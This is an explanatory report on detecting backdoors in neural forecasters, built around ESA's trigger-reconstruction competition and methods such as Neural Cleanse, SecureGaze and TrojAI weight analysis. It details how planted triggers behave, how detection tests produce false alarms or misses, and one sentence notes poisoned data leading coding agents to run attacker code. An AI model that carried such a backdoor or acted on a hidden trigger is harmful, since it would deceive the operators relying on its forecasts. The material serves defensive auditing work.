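Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025 by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, writes that none of them reached a satellite in orbit and that the sector's weak point is on the ground. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) found at least 25 operations connected with that war between 28 February and 30 April 2026.

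In the best-known example, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network in February 2022 without touching the satellite (Infosecurity Magazine, *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*). Forecasting models are also exposed mostly on the ground, because operators store telemetry and train models there.

Two other intrusions came closer to the kind of systems a poisoner would need. ESA confirmed a breach of a small number of external servers used for unclassified joint engineering work (HuffPost Greece, *Ευρωπαϊκός Οργανισμός Διαστήματος*). The hackers claimed to have taken about 200 gigabytes, reportedly including source code, access tokens and passwords. In October 2026, Beyond Gravity, a Swiss company that makes parts for Ariane rockets and NASA, reported a targeted attack in which the intruders stole data (iXBT, 2026, *Швейцарскую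 космическую компанию Beyond Gravity атаковали хакеры*). Both were thefts, and neither report mentions altered telemetry or models, but they show that outsiders can get into the systems of an agency and its suppliers.

There is much less evidence of poisoned models in use. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Tests that applied TrojAI's methods to models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. People have found cruder attacks, such as model files that contain malicious code. According to a press report, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also sabotaged the training of a model. Coding agents are a more recent concern. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead them to run an attacker's code.

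There is no publicly known case of a poisoned forecaster in operation, at a space agency or elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a backdoor stays dormant in normal use and few operators have tools to look for one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that space operators often record incidents as anomalies, contractors deal with them quietly, and governments classify some of them. A simpler explanation is that few operators yet let a neural forecaster influence important decisions, and an attacker who has already broken into a ground network can usually do more damage by easier means.

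## Detection: deciding whether a model has a backdoor

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor before trying to recover the trigger. Detection is a yes-or-no test that can fail by flagging a clean model (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a poisoned one (a miss). A test that flags 4 of 50 clean models and 45 of 50 poisoned ones has a false-alarm rate of 8 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent. Most tests compute a score for each model and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

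Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare tests without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A test can detect a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger, for example by finding unusual weights. A trigger search isn't enough to detect a backdoor, because it returns its best candidate for any model, clean or poisoned. The auditor still needs a rule for when to reject that candidate and answer "no trigger".

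### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) gives a rule for deciding whether an image classifier has a backdoor. It assumes that a backdoor lets a smaller change to an image produce the attacker's chosen label. Making a clean classifier label any handwritten digit as a 7 usually requires changing much of the image, but a few pixels may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor that targets 7.

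The auditor starts with some clean images and one class, and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign all the images to that class. The patch consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which ranges from 0 where a pixel stays as it is to 1 where the pattern replaces it. The altered image is $(1-m)x + mp$. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

$$\text{average error in predicting the chosen class} + \lambda \sum m ,$$

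where a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller patches. The auditor repeats the search for every class and gets one patch size for each.

The second step compares the sizes. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 need patches of 80, 95, 88, 102, 91, 85, 97, 20, 93 and 89 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The patch for the digit 7 is 70 pixels below the median, or 9.4 of these 7.4-pixel units. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose patch is more than 2 units below the median, so it flags 7 but not 0, which has the next smallest patch at 1.3 units below. The other nine classes serve as the comparison group, so the auditor needs no clean model.

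This comparison fails when classes differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a class with strong features of its own can stand out in a clean model and cause a false alarm. In a poisoned model, such a class can stand out about as much as the attacker's class and hide it. Reese and colleagues describe a remedy called Ex-Ray, which checks whether a candidate trigger only reproduces ordinary differences between two classes. It raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent. Searching every class is also slow. In a TrojAI round on object detection, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes.

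### Forecasts have no list of classes

An auditor cannot repeat the search for every possible target forecast. Even if each of the 1,200 numbers in an ESA forecast could take only ten values, there would be 10<sup>1200</sup> targets.

The competition's copying rule removes this difficulty from the first step, because each candidate trigger determines the response to look for. Kotowski and colleagues could therefore adapt Neural Cleanse's search for their baseline method. The second step still has no counterpart, because one search on one forecaster produces one best candidate, and there are no results for other classes to compare it with when judging whether its size or effect is abnormal.

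Channels are a poor substitute because the competition models have only three, and these may respond differently to the same change even in a clean model. If a trigger affects two channels, the outlier is the unaffected one, and if it affects all three, there may be no outlier.

### What gaze estimation shows

The same problem arises in models that estimate where a person is looking from a photograph of the face. The output is a pair of angles, and the backdoor makes the model report one fixed direction whenever the trigger is present. Because the number of possible directions is infinite, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, searched for a change to the images that makes the model's outputs nearly the same, which doesn't require guessing the target in advance. Suppose the model estimates horizontal angles of −20, 5 and 15 degrees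 for three photographs, and a candidate trigger changes these to 2, 3 and 4. The variance falls from 217 to 0.7, and the average of 3 degrees is an estimate of the attacker's target.

The search can succeed without finding a real trigger by blurring or distorting the eyes so that even a clean model gives similar answers for everyone. *SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025), a later version of the method, therefore limits changes to the pixels that affect the output most. It also requires the angles between the network's internal features and its output weights to vary much less with the trigger than without it. Without this second requirement, the test flagged all 20 clean models.

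SecureGaze compares a suspect model with other models instead of comparing classes. Du and colleagues trained ten clean models, measured how much the search had to change the images for each, and set the threshold two standard deviations below the mean. They classify a suspect model as poisoned if the search changes the images by less than this threshold.

On one dataset, the test found all 20 poisoned models for each of five attacks but also flagged 3 of 20 clean models. On a second dataset, it missed one poisoned model across the five attacks and flagged 2 of 20 clean models. These false alarm rates are 15 and 10 percent, whereas the threshold would flag only about 2 percent of clean models if the scores were normally distributed and their mean and spread were known exactly. The test estimates the spread from only ten models. Lowering the weight of the internal-feature requirement from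 800 to 600 increased the false alarms from 3 to 11.

Du and colleagues also tried a direct adaptation of Neural Cleanse, in which the search adjusts the target direction along with the patch. Across four attacks, its AUC was 0.385 on one dataset and 0.419 on the other, compared with 0.998 and 0.986 for SecureGaze. Scores below 0.5 mean the poisoned models tended to need larger changes than the clean ones, the opposite of what Neural Cleanse assumes.

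For a forecaster whose backdoor copies the trigger, the forecasts themselves do not become constant, because each still follows its own context. The response might be constant, but that alone is weak evidence. In a linear forecaster without a constant term,

$$f(X+\delta)-f(X)=f(\delta),$$

so every pattern $\delta$ produces exactly the same response in every context, even if the model is clean. N-HiTS is not linear, but it may come close for small changes. Looking for steady responses would therefore produce many suspects, and the auditor would again need clean models for comparison.

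### Using clean models as the comparison

Li and colleagues object to detectors that need a clean model from the same domain, because anyone who has such a model could use it instead of the suspect one. This objection is fair for a purchased classifier but weaker for a satellite forecaster. The forecaster's clean predecessor may be out of date, but it can still show what a normal response looks like.

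Testing the suspect model's best candidate on the predecessor is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the search chose that pattern for working well on the suspect. The pattern will probably work less well on any other model, even if both are clean. Kotowski and colleagues avoided this problem because they already knew the triggers when they checked that the clean model did not react to them. An auditor could avoid it by fine-tuning several copies of the predecessor on trusted data, running the full search on each, and comparing the best scores. If the suspect's best candidate has a copying score of 0.9 and those of 20 clean copies range from 0.2 to 0.4, the gap is hard to attribute to the search.

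A check that needs much less computation is to add short spikes to one channel at a time. The competition's baseline uses this to choose which channels to search, skipping any that show no significant response. If no channel responds significantly, the method returns zeros, which amounts to a result of no trigger.

Testing with spikes can miss a backdoor that needs a longer shape. The spike's direction may matter, because max pooling can remove a single downward spike from the input to N-HiTS blocks with large pooling windows. A clean model may respond to spikes, so this test also needs a threshold.

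### Looking at the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running it to make forecasts. In the usual form that Reese and colleagues describe, the auditor collects many models known to be clean or poisoned and summarises the weights of each with numbers such as the mean, the spread and the largest singular values of each layer. The auditor then trains a second, much simpler model on these numbers to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. Judging a new model takes little time because the method doesn't search for a trigger.

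TrojAI compared this approach with trigger inversion over several years. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report under each heading in each of eight rounds.

| TrojAI round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
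| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

In the eight earlier rounds, from June 2020 to September 2021, the best inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. The table supports a weaker claim, since weight analysis did as well or better in five of the eight rounds. Some results in the right-hand column also didn't come from inversion. The reinforcement-learning detector examines how a model's outputs respond to small changes in ordinary inputs and never reconstructs a trigger.

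A high AUC does not give an operator a usable threshold. TrojAI at first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, but switched to AUC because teams were spending so much time calibrating their probabilities. In August 2020 one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance. But its probabilities were unreliable. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50 percent" for every model.

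Each approach has weaknesses that matter for forecasting. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and it struggles with triggers that resemble ordinary data. Weight analysis often does not carry over to another architecture, and it gives no pattern for an engineer to inspect. Weight analysis is hardest when a large network has a simple task, because the spare weights leave room to hide a backdoor. ESA's forecaster seems to fit that description, with 12.7 million weights for three periodic channels.

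All of ESA's test models are fine-tuned copies of one clean model. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where possible, partly because a shared starting point makes detection much easier. One TrojAI method subtracted the original weights and examined only the change, which raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in the first object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. In the second object-detection round, the AUC stayed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

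A shared starting point also keeps the neurons in the same order. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same calculation with their neurons arranged differently, so comparing their individual weights is misleading. Sorting the weights by value raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from scratch. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, where the models typically started from pretrained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture, probably because it discarded useful information about the positions of the changed weights.

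To apply this to forecasters, an auditor could fine-tune some copies of the clean model on trusted telemetry and others on telemetry with invented triggers, then train a classifier on the weight changes. The classifier might recognise only the invented triggers. In a small image experiment, a classifier trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another reached an AUC of up to 0.99. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark.

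### Model 37

The competition tested for false alarms with only one model, model 37, which had no trigger. The correct answer for it was a table of zeros, which puzzled many participants, who had expected every model to have a trigger.

When the correct answer was a table of zeros, the scoring gave no credit for a nearly correct one. Such a table has no range, so the organisers divided errors by 0.000000001 and capped each term at 1. A reconstruction with 0.001 in every position would have received the worst possible score. A team could get a perfect score only by deciding to submit zeros.

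Of the 217 teams, 170 had a perfect score on model 37 in at least one submission. However, a blank submission, with zeros for all 45 models, also scores perfectly on this model, and the organisers published the score of such a submission as a reference point. The 170 include any team that submitted one, so the count is weak evidence of how many teams had a method that could recognise a clean model.

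The two best teams did not provide a clear test either. The winner's method set a channel to zero if all its values were below 0.005, and the winner stopped optimising the candidate for model 37. The runners-up set the whole table to zero by hand because their search consistently failed to converge. Failure to converge could be a useful sign that there is nothing to find, but only if it happens regularly on clean models and rarely on poisoned ones, and one model is not enough to establish that.

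The third-placed team submitted zeros instead of a reconstruction for model 25, which did have a trigger. In a detection test, that would have been a miss. The competition didn't require a separate yes-or-no answer on whether each model had a backdoor, so there is no miss rate to compare with the result on model 37.

### How many clean models a test needs

If a test's false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance that it raises no false alarm on $n$ independent clean models is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

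$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With model 37 as the only clean model, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 95 percent. A test that wrongly flags 19 of every 20 clean models would still pass model 37 one time in 20, so a correct result on it is very weak evidence that the false-positive rate is low.

| Clean models tested, with no false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
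|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The same reasoning applies to the gaze models. SecureGaze flagged none of the 20 clean models on another gaze dataset and on each of two head-pose datasets, so the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 14 percent for each dataset. Where it flagged 3 of 20, the upper bound is about 34 percent. Du and colleagues list the 3-of-20 result once for each of the five attacks, but they used the same 20 clean models every time, so the five entries are not 100 separate trials.

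The competition's models could provide much stronger evidence about missed backdoors. If a detector flagged all 44 poisoned models, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 6.6 percent, at least for triggers of this kind. Clean models are in short supply, but they are easier to make than poisoned ones. Anyone with the clean predecessor, the training code and trusted telemetry can fine-tune 59 of them.

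The 59 clean models would need to differ in the way that real updates differ. Du and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the training images, but trained all the models for a given dataset on the same images. For a forecaster, variation in the telemetry matters more, because a clean model can learn an unusual response from a manoeuvre or an ageing sensor. Mission1's 14 years would supply about 168 monthly updates, although neighbouring months resemble each other and so provide less evidence than independent trials. The auditor would also have to fix the threshold before testing on these models, since a threshold chosen to clear all 59 would guarantee no false alarms among them.

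## Reconstruction: how a trigger is searched for

An auditor who suspects a backdoor next has to find the pattern that triggers it. In the ESA competition, this pattern is a table of 225 numbers, covering 3 channels and 75 time steps, which is far too many to try every combination. Kotowski and colleagues began by probing their models with preset patterns, an approach they call naive because it works only if the trigger resembles one of the presets.

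To find an unknown trigger, a search needs a formula, called a loss, that scores each candidate so that it can keep changes that lower the score. The leading teams used different losses, but most favored candidates that were sizeable, drew a strong response from the model, and closely resembled that response.

The losses described below also share the assumption that the copy appears at the same position in the forecast as the candidate does in the context. This fits the 400-step spacing of the planted triggers. If that spacing is measured from the start of one trigger to the start of the next, a trigger that begins at step 181 of the context should reappear at step 181 of the forecast.

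### The organisers' baseline

The baseline method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(\delta) + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{track}}(\delta) - 0.5\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the candidate trigger. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the absolute difference between the poisoned model's forecasts with and without the candidate, and its minus sign rewards a strong effect. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{track}}$ is the absolute difference between the altered context and the forecast made from it, so this term rewards a forecast that follows the shape of its own input. $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the size of the candidate, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Its minus sign rewards large candidates. Kotowski and colleagues chose the three weights by experiment.

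The baseline searches only the channels that respond to its test with short spikes, which probably makes the search easier. *TimeGuard* tested a defence called IMS, which synthesises a trigger over all channels at once. IMS had almost no effect on the PEMS03 traffic data, where the attacks altered 30 percent of the channels. Forecasts triggered by a fixed pattern missed the attacker's target by 17.73 with the defence and 17.77 without it. *TimeGuard* suggests that the unaffected channels dilute the gradients and smear the reconstructed trigger. ESA's models have only three channels, so the dilution should be milder.

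The baseline then searches each remaining channel separately, starting from all zeros. It runs AdamW, a variant of gradient descent, for 200 epochs (rounds) and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. It then smooths that candidate with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a short curve to each group of neighbouring values and replaces the middle value with the curve's value at that point.

The step size may be one reason the baseline reconstructs triggers only roughly. AdamW can move each value by up to about the learning rate in one step, however small the derivative. The baseline's learning rate starts at 0.2 and falls by 10% every 20 epochs, to about 0.08 in the last 20. Several planted triggers never exceed 0.05, so a single step can overshoot the whole trigger. The method therefore depends on passing close to a good candidate at some point and keeping it.

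### The empty-trigger trap

The baseline rewards large candidate triggers, although Neural Cleanse, which inspired it, rewards small patches. Neural Cleanse can safely favor small patches because an empty patch doesn't make an image classifier choose the attacker's label. But a forecaster copies an empty trigger perfectly, since adding nothing to the context changes nothing in the forecast, so a loss that rewards only faithful copying is lowest when the trigger is all zeros.

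The earlier six-step temperature example illustrates the problem. The context rises from 20 to 25, the poisoned model forecasts 26.0, 27.1, 28.0, 28.9, 30.0 and 31.0, and the planted trigger is 1, 3, 1 at steps 2 to 4. The table compares the planted trigger with an empty candidate and with 6, 6, 6, which the model is assumed to ignore. The copying error is the size of the difference between the response and the candidate. The baseline loss here averages its first two terms over the six steps, so 6, 6, 6 gets 2 × 18.2/6 − 0.5 × 10.39, or about 0.9. The last column uses the competition winner's loss, explained below.

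| Candidate | Response | Copying error | Baseline loss | Winner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.9, 2.8, 1.1 | 0.24 | 9.1 | −19.5 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

A search that minimised the copying error would return the empty candidate, because the model reproduces the true trigger with a small error. The baseline loss correctly ranks the true trigger above the empty candidate, but it ranks 6, 6, 6 above both, even though that candidate has no effect. The forecast is 6 degrees warmer than the context, so adding 6 degrees to the context brings it close to the forecast the model would have made anyway, and the tracking term scores this as a success.

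The steady warming exaggerates the flaw. ESA's three channels are periodic, so the context and the forecast should look more alike, and averaging over many contexts would cancel some of the remaining gap. Still, the search needs to compare the triggered forecast with the ordinary forecast plus the candidate, as the top two teams did.

Starting from zeros also gives the tracking term too much influence on the first step. The derivatives of the other two terms are undefined when the candidate is all zeros, and software usually sets them to zero. The first step then depends only on the mismatch between context and forecast, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

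Alun Griffith, who finished seventh, dealt with the trap in two stages. The first loss rewarded amplitude along with a strong and similar response. Once the search had found a trigger, a second loss added terms that favoured smoothness and penalised excessive amplitude.

The gaze-estimation search by Du and colleagues needs its requirement on the network's internal features because of a related failure. Without that requirement, the search could not make the outputs alike, so it lowered its loss by shrinking the changes to the images instead. Their test treats a small change as a sign of a backdoor, so it flagged every clean model. These were false alarms, whereas an auditor whose search on a forecaster fails this way would see a table of zeros and might conclude that the model is clean.

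### The winner's ratio

Ambros Marzetta, who won the competition as AmbrosM, avoided the trap by dividing the strength of the response by the copying error. Let

$$G(\delta) = f_p(X+\delta) - f_p(X)$$

be the poisoned model's response to a candidate. Marzetta's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{\lVert G(\delta)\rVert}{\lVert G(\delta)-\delta\rVert^{1.3} + 0.0001}.$$

For an empty candidate, the numerator is zero and the denominator is 0.0001, so the loss is 0. This is the highest possible loss, so the empty candidate is now among the worst instead of the best. A large candidate that produces no response from the model also has a loss of 0. For the true trigger in the example, the response has size 3.14 and the copying error is 0.24, which gives a loss of −19.5.

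The exponent of 1.3 influences the size of the answer. Suppose the copying error is always a tenth of the response. With an exponent of 1 and no added constant, the loss would be −10 at every size. With Marzetta's formula, it is about −12 for a response of size 5, −24 for 0.5 and −45 for 0.05. Among equally faithful candidates, smaller ones therefore get a lower loss, which discourages the search from moving toward huge values. The added 0.0001 keeps the search from shrinking the response to zero, since the loss at size 0.001 is only about −9.

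The ratio becomes very steep near a good answer. Reducing the copying error in the temperature example from 0.24 to 0.01 would lower the loss from about −20 to about −1,200. This steepness may explain why Marzetta's gradient descent uses a learning rate of only 0.000001. It also means the loss gives little guidance far from a trigger, so the search needs a reasonable starting point.

### From 35 shapes to one candidate

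To find that starting point, Marzetta tried 35 shapes, including oscillations, straight lines, steps and square waves, in different combinations of channels. The program added each shape to the context starting at steps 180, 183, 186, 189 and 192, and kept the shape with the lowest average loss. This resembles the preset probing that the organisers had abandoned, but here the preset only has to be close enough for the later steps to improve it.

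The list is based on the assumption that a person designed the trigger and chose a simple shape that stands out on a plot. The starting magnitude came from the example in the competition's documentation. Both guesses suited this test set, where most triggers are recognisable shapes such as sine waves and pulses. They are much less suited to an attack like BackTime, because there a network generates the triggers.

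The program then made 16 kinds of small changes to the best shape, such as scaling, shifting, smoothing, tilting and squeezing it. These changes move many values together. If a square wave has the right timing but half the right height, scaling it once can correct it, whereas gradient descent has to adjust every value.

Gradient descent then refined the values individually for up to 600 epochs. It used batches of 32, with the candidate at random positions in the clean data, and cut the learning rate to a fifth whenever progress stalled. A momentum of 0.5 added half of the previous step to each new one, which evens out differences between batches.

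For this to work, Marzetta had to assume that fine-tuning had minimised the copying error for a single trigger, that the model copies most other patterns less well, and that the ratio therefore has a local minimum near the true trigger. Assuming a single trigger was safe because the organisers had disclosed that there was only one. A model with two backdoors could have two minima, and a search that returns only its best candidate would miss one of them.

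Marzetta's last step set a channel to zero if none of its values reached 0.005. The runners-up instead set a channel to zero if the root mean square of its values was below 0.005. Their rule would delete a single spike of 0.04 in an otherwise empty 75-step channel, because the channel's root mean square is about 0.0046, but Marzetta's rule would keep it.

### Fixed-point iteration

Between gradient descent and the final clean-up, Marzetta used a refinement that needs no loss at all. The program adds the candidate to a context, measures the response, and uses the response as the next candidate. If the model copies its trigger exactly, then

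$$G(T) = T,$$

and a candidate that has reached the trigger stops changing. Mathematicians call such a $T$ a fixed point of $G$, and call the repeated replacement fixed-point iteration. The eighth- and ninth-placed teams also used the model's response as a new candidate.

The method works only from certain starting points. To see why, reduce the trigger to a single number $d$ and suppose that the model's response is

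$$G(d) = \frac{2.5\,d^2}{1+d^2}.$$

The model hardly responds to a small $d$, and its response to a large $d$ levels off below 2.5. Setting $G(d) = d$ gives either $d = 0$ or $d^2 - 2.5d + 1 = 0$, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 2. In this example, the attacker planted $d = 2$. The table shows the results of repeatedly replacing $d$ with $G(d)$ from two starting guesses.

| Replacements | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.7 |
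|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.822 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 1.008 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 1.260 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 1.534 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 1.755 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 1.887 |

The first guess collapses to the empty trigger, while the second climbs towards 2. UBC's *Fixed points*, a course summary from the University of British Columbia, gives the rule behind this. A fixed point attracts nearby guesses if the slope of the function there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is

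$$G'(d) = \frac{5d}{(1+d^2)^2},$$

which is 0 at $d = 0$, 1.6 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.4 at $d = 2$. The reason, as UBC's *Lesson 4* explains, is that each replacement shrinks or stretches the distance to a nearby fixed point. A guess of 2.1 becomes 2.038, so an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.04. A guess of 0.51 becomes 0.516, so its distance from 0.5 grows from 0.01 to 0.016.

The starting guess therefore has to be above 0.5. In this toy case, a guess that is much too large still works, since 5 becomes 2.40, then 2.13, then 2.05. A guess that is too small fails, and a guess of zero never moves. Marzetta's earlier steps supply a candidate of about the right shape and size. With a real network, a very large candidate may be less safe because it could push the input far outside anything in the training data.

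Starting from 0.7, gradient descent on the copying error $|G(d)-d|$ would settle at 0.5, a quarter of the planted value, because the error falls as $d$ moves towards 0.5. Gradient descent on Marzetta's ratio would also lead to 0.5 from this start, even though the ratio is four times better at 2. Repeated replacement moves away from 0.5, so it can escape this wrong answer. This illustrates the claim by Kotowski and colleagues that fixed-point iteration can overcome limits in the design of the loss.

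For a real trigger, the slope becomes a table of 225 × 225 derivatives, and repeated replacement has to shrink small errors in every direction. It may fail to shrink errors in timing. Trigger 20, the short burst of waves, also works when it comes slightly early or late. If the model reproduces a late burst with the same delay, the slope in that direction is 1, and the replacements leave the timing error unchanged.

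In the extreme case, a clean forecaster repeats the last 400 readings. It copies every candidate trigger, so the slope is 1 in all directions and the search returns whatever pattern it started with. Reaching a fixed point is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until the auditor has run the same procedure on a clean model.

Even when the replacements converge, they converge to the model's version of the trigger, which can differ from the planted one. In the temperature example, a search that had found the planted values 1, 3, 1 would replace them with 0.9, 2.8, 1.1. The organisers stopped fine-tuning as soon as the response was good enough, so their models probably have some difference of this kind. Marzetta found the replacements very effective for some triggers but still needed gradient descent to get closer to the best answer.

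The method also depends on knowing the delay. If the copy appeared ten steps later than expected, each replacement would shift the candidate another ten steps, and after eight replacements it would be entirely outside the 75-step window. An auditor who does not know the delay could first find where the response occurs and extract that part of the forecast.

### Why the position has to vary

Kotowski and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy of the two best solutions to testing each candidate at several positions in the context. Part of the benefit probably comes from the pooling in N-HiTS. Its blocks keep only the largest value in each pooling window, so some candidates that a block cannot distinguish at one position become distinguishable after a small shift.

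Suppose a block max-pools a context of zeros in pairs, and the auditor adds the candidate 1, 3. If both values fall in the same pair, the pooled value is 3, and the candidate 0, 3 gives the same result. Moving the candidate by one step puts its values in different pairs, so the pooled values are 1 and 3 for the first candidate and 0 and 3 for the second. Averaging the loss over both positions therefore lets the search determine the candidate's first value, which it could not do from the original position alone.

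Both the number of positions and the choice of positions therefore matter. Marzetta's first five positions are three steps apart, so they cover every possible alignment with a pooling window of 4. The runners-up began their candidates at steps 25, 125, 225 and 325. These are spread across the whole context, but they all have the same alignment with such a window because they are 100 steps apart and 100 is a multiple of 4.

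Varying the position and the context also filters out accidental patterns. Contexts slide along the series during fine-tuning, so the planted trigger appears at many positions, and the model should respond to it at most of them. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one context may stop working a few steps away, so averaging the loss penalises it while preserving the part of the response that comes from the trigger.

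### The runners-up's evolutionary search

The second-placed team, ESA Sports, consisted of Atul Pande, Lalit Chandra Routhu and Swapnil Srivastava from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna. They kept a population of 100 candidate triggers instead of improving a single one. The starting population combined smooth pulses, sine waves, random noise and zeros, so it depended less on guessing the trigger's shape than Marzetta's list did.

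The search represents each candidate as a base shape multiplied by a scale, plus a shift. For example, a base of 1, 3, 1 with a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 gives 3, 7, 3. The base, scale and shift are each 3-by-75 tables, so the search uses 675 numbers to describe a candidate of 225. The extra numbers let it change a candidate's height while keeping its shape.

The search ran for 50 generations. In each one, the program picked parents through tournaments between candidates, which the candidate with the lowest loss won. A new candidate took the first part of its base shape from one parent and the rest from the other. The program blended the parents' scales and shifts, then added a little random noise to the result. Joining two half-correct shapes can produce a candidate that gradient descent would not reach from either parent. The best 20 percent of each generation also received five steps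 of gradient descent, or about 5,000 steps over the whole run.

The 12 terms in the loss fall into four groups by purpose. The last column gives each group's contribution to the loss for a one-cycle sine wave of amplitude 0.05 in one channel, when the model's response is negligible and looks nothing like the wave. The calculation assumes that half of the matching terms cover the 75-step window and the other half cover the whole forecast.

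| Purpose | Terms and weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the candidate's values | Mean absolute error (1.0, twice), mean squared error (0.2, twice), size of the error (0.4, twice) | 0.26 |
| Matching its shape | Cosine distance (0.6 and 0.4) | about 0.6 |
| Rewarding size | Size with values capped at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 (0.005, 0.001 and 0.0002) | −0.002 |
| Rewarding smoothness | Mean squared change between neighbouring steps (0.002) | 0.000000006 |

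One of the two terms for the size of the error is printed with a plus sign, while the others have a minus. With the plus, it would penalise the model for copying the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues describe the term as enforcing a precise match, so the plus is presumably a mistake, and the table assumes a minus.

Cosine distance measures whether two sets of numbers have the same proportions. It is 0 for 1, 3, 1 and 2, 6, 2, and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. It is useful for comparing a candidate trigger with the model's response, meaning the change in the forecast, but much less useful for comparing complete forecasts. Suppose the forecast is steady at 20 and adding the candidate 1, 3, 1 raises it by 1, 1, 1. The distance between response and candidate is 0.13. The distance between the complete forecast 21, 21, 21 and 21, 23, 21, which is 20 plus the candidate, is only 0.001 because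 the steady level of 20 dominates both.

The cosine term was probably also the main reason the search avoided the empty trigger. The cosine of a table of zeros is undefined, but software commonly treats it as no resemblance, which adds 0.6 to the loss. The three terms that reward size change the loss by only 0.002 for the sine wave. They stop rewarding a value once it reaches 0.2, which builds in an assumption that the trigger is fairly small.

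The smoothness term had almost no effect. Even a candidate that alternated between 0.05 and −0.05 at every step would have added less than 0.00001 to the loss. The smoothing came from the Savitzky–Golay filter that the team, like the organisers, applied at the end. A common version of this filter, which fits a quadratic curve to five points, barely changes a slow sine wave, but it turns each 0.05 in the alternating pattern into about −0.02. The filter therefore favours smooth triggers much more strongly than the loss does, and it can damage a candidate that the search got right.

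### Comparing weights and explanations

Kotowski and colleagues had expected some teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models. Such a comparison could reveal a trigger through singular value decomposition, a mathematical tool that splits a table of weight changes into simple parts and ranks them by strength. Each part links one input pattern to one output pattern.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer with two neurons and three inputs by

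$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & -0.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows are multiples of 1, 3, 1, so the decomposition has a single part, and its input pattern is the trigger up to scale and sign. Real training can have a similar effect. In ordinary gradient descent, each example changes a layer's weights in proportion to the input the layer received, so a frequently repeated trigger leaves a trace in the rows. The first layer of each N-HiTS block receives pooled readings, so an auditor could plot its input patterns as short time series.

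Real weight changes would be much harder to interpret because fine-tuning also adapts the model to recent telemetry, the trigger appears at hundreds of positions as the context slides past it, and pooling removes detail. The decomposition might return a blend of shifted triggers and ordinary cycles. Even a blurred pattern could be a useful starting guess for gradient descent or fixed-point iteration. Fine-tuning copies of the clean model on trusted data would show which patterns come from ordinary adaptation.

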